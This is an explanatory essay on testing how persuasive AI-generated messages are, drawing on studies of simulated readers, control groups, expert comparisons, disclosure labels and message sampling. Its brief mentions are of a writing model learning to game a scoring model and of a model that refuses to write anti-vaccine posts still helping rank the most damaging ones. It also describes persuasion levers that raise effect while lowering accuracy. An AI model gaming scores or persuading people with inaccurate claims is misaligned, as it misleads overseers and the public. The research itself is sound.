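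A delta is an imperfect measure of changed opinion. A poster may not award one because an earlier reply had already made the point, or because they never read the reply. A reply that starts a discussion counts as unpersuasive even if the poster is persuaded a few rounds later, and a small concession counts the same as a complete reversal. Without a control group, nobody knows who would have changed their mind anyway. Even a perfect simulated reader would disagree with labels this noisy some of the time, so the low kappas overstate how poorly the models do, though it is hard to say by how much.

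In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked people directly for their opinions instead of relying on deltas. 391 people in the UK gave their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then simulated each participant, using prompts that gave the person's demographic details, personality traits, familiarity with the topic and actual starting opinion.

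With that information, five of the six models produced final opinions with no significant bias in either direction. When the models had to generate the starting opinions from the rest of the description, all six failed to match people's final opinions. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference in the three models the researchers tested this way.

The success with real starting opinions is less impressive than it sounds, because people often kept their first opinion and a program that simply copied it would also have come fairly close. The simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to predict which of the three comments a participant would find most convincing. The average correlations between their rankings and the participants' were all between −0.04 and 0.02, which is no better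 than chance. The participants disagreed a good deal among themselves, which makes any individual's ranking hard to predict, but a team choosing between two messages still needs a reliable ranking.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for simulated readers comes from predicting group averages. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 measured effects (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond in each experimental group, and compared the groups as the original researchers had. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

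The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling published results.

This can be reconciled with a kappa of 0.178 because the studies asked models to predict different things. Chen and colleagues asked them to predict one particular poster's reaction to one reply. An average over hundreds of people is much easier to predict because individual quirks cancel out. The 70 experiments also covered many different subjects, and a model can do well across subjects without being able to rank the messages within any of them.

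Suppose two messages about congestion charges have true effects of 1 and 2 points, two about recycling have effects of 5 and 6, and two about school meals have effects of 9 and 10. A model predicts 2 and 1 for congestion charges, 6 and 5 for recycling, and 10 and 9 for school meals. Its predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.95 across the six messages, but it ranks the less effective message higher on every topic.

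Megastudies, which are single large experiments that test many treatments at once, are a better guide to choosing messages. The *Nature* paper covered 15 megastudies with 606 effects and found lower correlations than in the main set, though they were comparable to those of expert forecasters. Matching the experts may not be much of an achievement, because political practitioners are bad at predicting which messages will work.

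GPT-4's predicted effects were also around twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary on the paper. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by Cui and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so a team using such a model would rarely find that a message has no effect.

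Results outside surveys are similar. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to correctly predict the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments in economics. The predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing collection. A test that only asks models to write messages would miss this use.

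### Checking a score against people

Whether an automated score is good enough depends on the messages and the audience, so a team has to check the score on its own messages and audience. Suppose the city has 500 drafts about the congestion charge. The team settles on a scoring model and prompt, scores every draft, then chooses 40 at random to test on people in a randomised experiment with a control group. If it tested only the top scorers, the scores would vary too little to show whether they predict persuasion. The drafts should be new, because a model may do unusually well on experiments that appeared in its training data.

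The team then calculates the correlation between the 40 messages' scores and their measured effects. The number of messages limits how precise this correlation can be. With 40 messages, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.70. Recruiting more people to read the same messages would do little to narrow the interval.

More readers per message do help with a different problem, which is noise in the measured effects. In the congestion-charge test, people's final answers have an unexplained spread of 16.8 points after allowing for their first answers. If the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and 100 people read each message, then even a perfect score would correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.51:

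1 ÷ √(1 + 16.8² ÷ 100) = 0.51

With 1,000 readers per message, the ceiling rises to 0.88. A correlation of 0.4 with 100 readers per message might therefore be a very good score, and a team that finds one should work out the ceiling before dismissing it.

If the drafts cover several topics, the team should calculate the correlation within each topic, to avoid being misled as in the recycling example. It should also calculate the correlation within each part of the audience. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. A simulation could therefore suggest that drivers and bus passengers need different messages when one message would work for both. In Reduce Meat, the ranking of the fifteen persuading models also changed with the simulated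 reader. The ranking for a reader described as easy to persuade correlated at −0.30 with the ranking for one described as hard to persuade.

More detailed descriptions of the audience may not solve this. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study of "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people. The study found that the twins do not yet reproduce those people's views.

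Researchers have to repeat the check for each new model, whether it writes the messages or scores them. Bickley warns that companies can change or retire their models without notice, so a team should record the exact version it used. A new writing model may produce messages unlike any in the original check. And if a developer trains the writing model to get higher scores, it may learn to produce whatever the scoring model rates highly, including features that have no effect on people.

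Even a good correlation doesn't justify replacing people altogether. Hullman and colleagues explain that predictions can be accurate on average and still give the wrong effect if their errors are related to what the experiment varies. If simulated readers overstate support for the charge by ten points with or without a message, the error cancels when the team compares the groups. But if they overstate it by two points more after message A than after no message, a true effect of one point is measured as three. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which model-generated labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

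Developers most want simulated readers for testing the most harmful messages, but nobody can ethically check those results against human readers. A team can validate its simulated readers on harmless messages that use similar techniques, though it then has to assume that the agreement with human readers carries over to the harmful ones.

### Adding predictions to a human sample

Instead of replacing people, researchers can use a model's predictions to make an experiment on people more precise. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including prediction-powered inference. For the average answer in one group of an experiment, the formula is

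estimate = H − λ(P<sub>h</sub> − P<sub>m</sub>)

Here H is the average answer of the people in the group, P<sub>h</sub> is the model's average prediction for those same people, and P<sub>m</sub> is its average prediction for a much larger number of unsurveyed people from the same population. Researchers use the data to choose the weight λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. This weight reflects how informative the predictions are, and falls towards zero if they are useless.

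Suppose 500 people read message B and then rate their support for the charge at 54 on average. The model predicts an average of 60 for these people and 58 for 10,000 others. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 54 − 0.5 × (60 − 58), or 53. The model's six-point overestimate for the 500 doesn't matter if it overestimates the others in the same way, because the calculation uses only the difference between the two predictions. That difference suggests that the 500 are slightly keener on the charge than the population they came from. The researchers repeat the calculation for the control group and subtract that estimate from the first to get the effect.

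Design-based supervised learning starts from the model's average for the large group and subtracts the model's error for the people the researchers surveyed. In this example that gives 58 − (60 − 54), or 52, the same result as the first formula with λ at 1. Researchers can also model how the error varies across kinds of readers and correct each prediction before averaging.

All of these methods need enough human participants to estimate the model's errors well, and those participants must represent the population or differ from it in ways the researchers can correct for. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a team with that many participants would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. The gains from adding a model have so far been small. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions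 would have given. Another study, which started from 100 human responses, found improvements of up to 14%.

The correlation between predicted and actual answers, *r*, explains why. With unlimited predictions, *n* participants are worth about as much as *n* ÷ (1 − *r*²) participants without predictions. A correlation of 0.3 makes 1,000 participants worth only about 1,100, while a correlation of 0.8 makes them worth almost 2,800. In the congestion-charge test, people's first answers already have a correlation of 0.8 with their second answers, and collecting them takes one extra question. A model's predictions are worth adding only if they contain information that the first answers don't.

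Language models may be able to stand in for human readers in some experiments. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several methods of using their predictions improve precision, and provides software for dividing a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

None of this can correct the score of an individual message that nobody has read. If the city tests 40 of its 500 drafts on people, it can improve its estimates for those 40, or for the average of all 500. For each of the other 460, it has only the model's prediction and the message-level correlation, which indicates how far to trust that prediction.

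## Choosing the control group and the comparison

A team that tests messages has to decide what the control group will do instead of reading them, and that choice determines what the result means. Suppose the city builds a chatbot to argue for the congestion charge, and people who talk to it rate their support at 58 on average afterwards. The table gives invented averages for five possible comparison groups.

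| What the comparison group does | Average support | Chatbot's lead | What could produce the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 8 | Anything about the session |
| Reads an unrelated article | 50.5 | 7.5 | Facts, arguments, or the experience of chatting with an AI |
| Chats with an AI about something else | 51 | 7 | Facts and arguments about the charge |
| Reads a fact sheet about the charge | 55 | 3 | Arguing, answering objections, choosing what to mention |
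| Chats with a human persuader | 54 | 4 | Any difference between the AI and these particular people |

The chatbot's effect could be anything from 3 to 8 points, and none of the figures would be wrong.

A group that gets no message provides a baseline, which is easy to overlook. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer two-option quiz questions while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding steered them towards one answer. The persuader was assigned at random to push the right or the wrong answer, so someone with no persuader would match the target about half the time. Quiz takers gave the target answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with human persuaders. Measured from 50%, Claude's effect was 17.5 percentage points and the human persuaders' was 9.9, a much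 larger relative difference than the 13% between the raw rates. The researchers also had a group take the quiz alone, which shows how often people answer correctly without a persuader.

People in a control group who get no message finish sooner, so they have less time to get bored or drop out. Giving them an unrelated text to read, as Bai and colleagues did, makes the sessions more alike. If the study tests a chatbot, an unrelated chat is a closer match because it takes about as long, requires the same typing and lets people form an impression of the AI, which could make them more agreeable on any subject. The topic has to be unrelated, since a chat about bus travel might affect views of a congestion charge. People who get the persuasive chat may still guess what the researchers hope to see.

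None of these comparisons separates persuasion from information. Many people don't know how many minutes a charge would cut from a bus journey, and learning it might change their view whoever told them. Comparing the chatbot with a fact sheet shows what the chatbot adds to the facts. But if the sheet lists the drawbacks of the charge as well as the benefits, the difference will also reflect the chatbot's one-sidedness. The cards in Akbulut and colleagues' study avoided that problem because they were one-sided too. A team could isolate the effect of being able to reply by having the comparison group read a transcript of someone else's conversation with the chatbot.

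Comparing the chatbot with human persuaders shows whether an organisation would gain influence by replacing people with AI. The answer depends on which people the study uses, and Liu and colleagues point out that human persuaders with no reason to try hard can make an AI look better than it is.

### Experts as the comparison

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made an unusual effort to find strong human persuaders to compare with AI. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. A computer assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The AI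 persuaders were leading models instructed to persuade by providing information. The effects below are in points, compared with the neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 a conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
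| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 a conversation, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | As before, but about £10 a conversation and eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the policies that everyone argued about. The AI's average across three experiments was 4.6 points higher than the debaters' result. If the human persuaders had all been random laypeople, the AI's lead would have been almost twice as large. Compared with only the AI persuaders in their own experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind.

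The table gives the lead for the coached debaters within their own experiment. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length did far more to close the gap. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues told a constrained version to write messages about as long as the debaters', and delayed each one by about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI was evidently no better than a good debater at persuading with short messages, and its usual lead came from writing more in less time.

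The constraint changed speed and length together, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. A team could find out by adding one version that writes long replies slowly and another that writes short replies immediately. The constraint also matched only the length of each message, so total length still differed. Multiplying average message length by the average number of turns gives roughly 280 words per conversation for the coached debaters, 350 for the constrained AI and 1,900 for the unconstrained one.

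Longer replies also contain more information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the volume of information explains much of the AI's lead. That is plausible, but they did not assign the number of claims at random, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. The chat platform may also have limited the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The unconstrained result is still realistic in this respect, since ordinary chatbots write quickly and at length.

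The AI's lead over human persuaders held on all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy and 3.7 at the 75th, possibly because people who already agreed had less room to move. Among those initially opposed, 48% were in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

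In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13 pence more each. The AI's effect was about three times the canvassers', but that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-pence difference. The interval for the difference runs from 11.3 to 18.1 pence, while the interval for the canvassers' own effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. All the conversations were in text, and the canvassers might have done better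 in person.

### What people believe about the writer

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was human, but a 300-word reply that arrives within a second strongly suggests an AI. Some of the gap between AI and human persuaders could come from what people believed about their partner. To measure the effect of this belief separately, researchers keep the writer the same and change what they tell people about the writer.

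In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so a large penalty for the AI label is unlikely.

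Because everyone read a message, the 9.74 points are only a before-and-after change. The comparison between labels is randomised, but it uses only four messages, one for each policy. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people had firm views, so the labels might matter more or less on a familiar and divisive issue.

In a conversation, people can argue back, so their beliefs about the source can also affect how much they argue. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought their partner was an AI argued less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought its position was fixed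 in advance, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the reverse when people debated COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who thought their partner was an AI and about 13 among those who thought it was human. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, apparently about a third of that group, and made no matching exclusion from the AI group. If those 87 had not changed their minds, the average fall across the full human-partner group would have been about 9 points.

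Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran similar debates with 955 people and found no significant difference between calling the model an AI and calling it an expert. But only 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, so the label may not have convinced many of them that they were talking to a person.

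These results may differ because people associate "AI" with different things in different settings. They may see an AI that discusses exercise as a machine not worth arguing with, and one that discusses COVID-19 as a source they don't trust. Ballot and colleagues' participants did rate the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human as experts, which would have made the two labels more alike, and their participants read a fixed message, so they had nobody to argue with.

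The result of a comparison can also depend on which outcome is measured. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to opposing arguments when they believed an AI had written them, though not necessarily more likely to change their opinions.

Warnings about a source's motives have had a clearer effect than labels that only identify the source as AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The people who saw this warning also wrote and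 argued more, which fits Tomaino's finding that people who argue less are easier to persuade. The partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than a warning that ChatGPT had biases with no particular political direction, so people were reacting to the direction of the bias as well as to being warned.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 British adults. A chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When the label also said that the chatbot was trying to persuade people and quoted its instructions, the change was 6.3 points. In every group, 98% or 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the plain label. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political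 persuasion*, also found that warnings roughly halved the change in opinion, even when they said only that language models can be prompted to persuade.

Disclosure had less effect in a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Labelling promoted products as "Sponsored" and telling people to expect promotions lowered the share who chose such a product from about 61% to 55.5%, but the difference was not significant. AI labels can matter more for pictures than for arguments, because a picture is evidence of an event only if it is real, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

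Percentages such as "28% less" need care because they measure persuasion by before-and-after changes. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nothing happens in between. In the congestion-charge test, the first and second answers correlate at 0.8. If the average is 50, people who first answer 20 will average about 26 the second time (50 − 0.8 × 30). If a chatbot always argued against people's first answers, those six points would look like its effect.

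Orchinik and Rand's chatbots usually argued against people's first answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion. Their comparison between people who did and did not see a warning is still sound, because the warnings were randomly assigned. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who held a misconception, which creates the same problem for before-and-after changes. If 0.20 of the 1.20-point change would have happened anyway, the strong warning removed 34% of the real effect (0.34 ÷ 1.00) instead of 28% (0.34 ÷ 1.20).

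Researchers also have to randomize what participants are told about the source, because asking them afterwards what they believed can mislead. PsyPost reports that, in a study of debates with GPT-4, people who believed they were debating an AI were more likely to shift their opinions. That belief may have made them easier to persuade, or they may have decided their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good.

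The warning experiments show that a message's persuasive effect can't be judged from its text alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their chatbot the same instructions in every group, and a notice outside the chat halved its effect. Scoring only the chatbot's messages would not have revealed the cause. A team should therefore test its messages with whatever labels and warnings real users will see, and repeat the test if those change.

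### Unfair comparisons

An AI conversation and a short leaflet by a human writer differ in author, length, format and the time they take. Suppose a leaflet about the charge raises support by 2 points and a conversation raises it by 5, whether a person or an AI writes them. The AI conversation would then beat the human leaflet by 3 points entirely because of its format, though the lead could be mistaken for the AI's skill. If the city is choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet, the comparison is still useful, but it can't show that AI is better at persuading than people are.

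Some experiments separate the effect of the source from the effect of the format by changing one at a time. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested human and AI persuaders in both one-off messages and live conversations. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-generated material about election misinformation as either an article or a chatbot conversation, varying the format while keeping AI as the source. Messages in the same format can still differ in length. In an experiment described in UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), the AI wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader.

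Researchers may also call an effect "AI persuasion" when plain information would have done the same. In the invented example at the start of this section, the chatbot produced an 8-point effect and a fact sheet produced 5 points. Boissin and colleagues argue that facts and evidence explain why AI conversations reduce conspiracy beliefs, but everyone in their experiment talked to the model, so nobody received the facts without a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral chat for comparison, but it contained no information about the policies. Neither experiment can show how much the conversation added to the facts.

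The fact sheet should cover the same claims as the chatbot, some of which may be false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. A team could give one group a sheet with all the chatbot's claims and another group a sheet with only those that passed a fact-check. If the first sheet moved people by 5 points and the second by 2, the unsupported claims would account for 3 points of the effect, so it would also be wrong to attribute the whole effect to plain information.

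## Testing many messages instead of one

In the congestion-charge test, message B raised support by four points, with an interval from 2.5 to 5.5. This result applies only to message B, but a city that plans to let the model write hundreds of messages, or that is choosing between two models, wants to know how persuasive a model's messages are in general. Given the same prompt again, the model would write a different message, which might raise support by two points or by six. The interval doesn't account for this variation because it covers only chance differences between the groups of people. Testing message B on 100,000 people would measure its effect almost exactly but wouldn't show how persuasive the model's other messages are.

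Psychologists had the same problem with words, which Herbert Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs by showing 50 people the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual analysis treated the 50 people as a sample from a larger population, but treated the 40 words as the whole language. If the nouns happened to be shorter, the experimenter would find a difference, and would find it again with new people and the same words. Simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, showed that in extreme cases the usual tests produce false positives at least ten times as often as they should. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, wrote that Clark's critique had a profound effect on how psychologists analysed such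 studies, but that researchers often misunderstood it.

Jackson and Jacobs (1983) brought the argument to research on persuasion in *Generalizing about Messages*. Brashers and Jackson (1999), in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*, summarise their proposal: researchers should represent each treatment with several messages and count the differences among those messages as a source of random variation. Some researchers disagreed, and *The search for reliable generalizations about messages* (1988) was still defending the proposal five years later. *The Messages Replication Factor* (1994) described the statistical treatment of messages as controversial. The team can ignore the messages it might have tested instead if the city will send out exactly the 25 it tested, but not if it wants to make claims about the model.

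### How many messages

Suppose the true effects of a model's messages vary around their average with a standard deviation of *t*. A team tests *k* messages, divides *n* people equally among them and puts another *n* people in the control group. The variance of the estimated average effect is

t²/k + 2s²(1 − r²)/n

where *s* is the standard deviation of people's answers and *r* is the correlation between their first and second answers. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors make the usual margin of error. More messages shrink only the first term, and more people shrink only the second.

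In the congestion-charge test, *s* is 28 and *r* is 0.8, so with 1,000 people per group the second term is 2 × 28² × 0.36 ÷ 1,000, or 0.56. If *t* is 1.5 points, the first term is 2.25 with one message and 0.09 with 25. The table gives the standard errors in points.

| Messages tested | 1,000 people per group | 10,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
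| 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Testing 25 messages instead of one halves the standard error with the same number of participants, while having ten times as many people read one message barely reduces it. When message B's four-point effect is used as evidence about the model, its interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because a team that has tested only one message can't estimate *t* and has to borrow a value from other experiments.

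The problem is worse when comparing two models. Suppose the models are equally persuasive on average and a team tests one message from each on 1,000 people. If its analysis treats the people as a sample but not the messages, it will find a significant difference about 51% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 25 messages from each model, the rate falls to about 9%, and an analysis that allows for variation among messages would bring it down to 5%.

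Studies often compromise on three messages per group. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used three messages by political consultants and three by GPT-4 for each side of three divisive American issues. GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates, by 3.4 when arguing for deportations, and by a non-significant 0.9 when arguing that elections are not rigged. The analysis described in the paper allows for differences among participants but not among messages. If *t* were 1.5 here too, the chance selection of three messages from the consultants and three from GPT-4 would by itself produce a margin of error of about 2.4 points. With that included, the 6.3-point lead would still be significant, but the 3.4-point lead probably would not. The eight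 consultants are also only a sample of writers. All were Democrats, and GPT-4's clear leads were on right-leaning messages.

### Drawing the messages

The formula assumes the team drew its messages at random from those the model would produce in use. To approximate this, the team should settle the prompts, the model version, its settings and the number of drafts before anyone reads any output. Otherwise staff will tend to keep rewriting the prompt until they like the results, and the test will partly measure their taste. If users will prompt the model in many ways, the team needs a range of prompts.

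The team should test messages on several topics if its claim is meant to extend beyond congestion charges. Suppose *t* is still 1.5, but most of the variation comes from the topic, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between topics and 0.9 between messages on the same topic. Twenty-five messages about one topic then leave an uncertainty of 1.2 points about the model's average across topics, however many people read them. One message on each of 25 topics leaves 0.3. Drafts from a single prompt raise a similar problem, because the team learns little more from 25 near-copies than from one message. When comparing two models, the team should give both the same prompts and topics, so that an easy topic helps both equally.

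Weak outputs have to stay in, because users will get them too. That includes refusals, which the team should also report separately.

Some organisations will have staff choose the best drafts, so it makes sense for them to test the messages they would send. The result then reflects both the model and the staff's choices, so the report should give the number of drafts, who chose among them and what rule they used. Someone who always picked the best of ten drafts would gain about 2.3 points over the average draft when *t* is 1.5. Real staff will gain less, since even political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages will work.

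A team can also have the model write a new message for every reader, as happens automatically in live conversations. The number of messages then equals the number of readers, and the first term of the formula shrinks almost to zero. However, the team can't learn which messages worked, because each has only one reader.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest example so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments involved 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, from 0 to 100, before and after talking with one of 19 models assigned to argue for that position. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

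Ten of the issues came directly from YouGov polls. To find more, the researchers collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o filter out the unsuitable ones, leaving 384. GPT-4o also wrote 360 positions across 15 policy areas, half of them liberal and half conservative. After removing unclear or awkward items by hand, the researchers had 697 issues in addition to the first ten. The model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. One was simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while the others recommended techniques such as storytelling, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) or giving plenty of facts and evidence.

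With this many models, prompts and issues, the researchers could measure how much each choice mattered.

| Change | Difference in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Second model picks the most promising reply, open models | +2.3 |
| Second model picks the most promising reply, commercial models | +0.6 |
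| Extra training on successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, compared with the basic prompt | +2.3 |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 |

The second to fifth rows concern post-training, the further training and adjustment that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The second model in the table is a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade best. At each turn, it chose from at least 12 candidate replies. When the reward model chose its replies, a small open model that can run on a laptop was about as persuasive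 as the August version of GPT-4o.

Across the experiments, the facts-and-evidence prompt had an effect of 10.6 points and the basic prompt 8.3, while moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. A team that tested only moral reframing would have underestimated how persuasive the models could be. Format also mattered, as conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

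The more persuasive prompts also produced more checkable claims per conversation, which the researchers call information density. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate.

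### Why the winner disappoints

Teams often test many messages to find the best one. The winner will usually do worse in use than in the test, because a message can come first by being persuasive, by happening to be shown to readers who were easier to persuade, or both.

Suppose the city tests 20 messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, which takes about 70 readers per message. The estimates will then have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (√(1.5² + 2²)). The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning message will look about 4.7 points better than the average message. But true differences between messages account for only 36% of the variance in the estimates (1.5² ÷ 2.5²), so the winner's expected true advantage is 36% of 4.7, or about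 1.7 points. That is still worth having, but if the city reported the full 4.7, it would overstate the expected gain by about 3 points.

Shrinkage applies this correction to every message by pulling each estimate towards the average:

corrected effect = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = t² ÷ (t² + standard error²)

If the 20 messages average three points and the winner scores 7.7, its corrected effect is 3 + 0.36 × 4.7, or 4.7. The team can estimate *t*² from the test by subtracting the squared standard error from the squared spread of the estimates (2.5² − 2² = 1.5²). Messages with fewer readers have larger standard errors, so the correction moves their estimates further towards the average. This makes them less likely to win because of a few enthusiastic answers.

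The amount of real variation between messages depends on the setting. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic or left-leaning American campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 video advertisements on about half a million respondents. The researchers had every eligible experiment, so campaigns could not hide their failures.

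| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 spread from 1.5, the figure in the article's text, to 1.4. On average, the spread was about half the size of the mean effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than their rivals. In absolute terms, though, the presidential advertisements hardly differed. If the city's 20 messages varied that little, with the same standard error of 2, the winner would still look 3.8 points better than average, but its expected true advantage would be less than 0.1 points.

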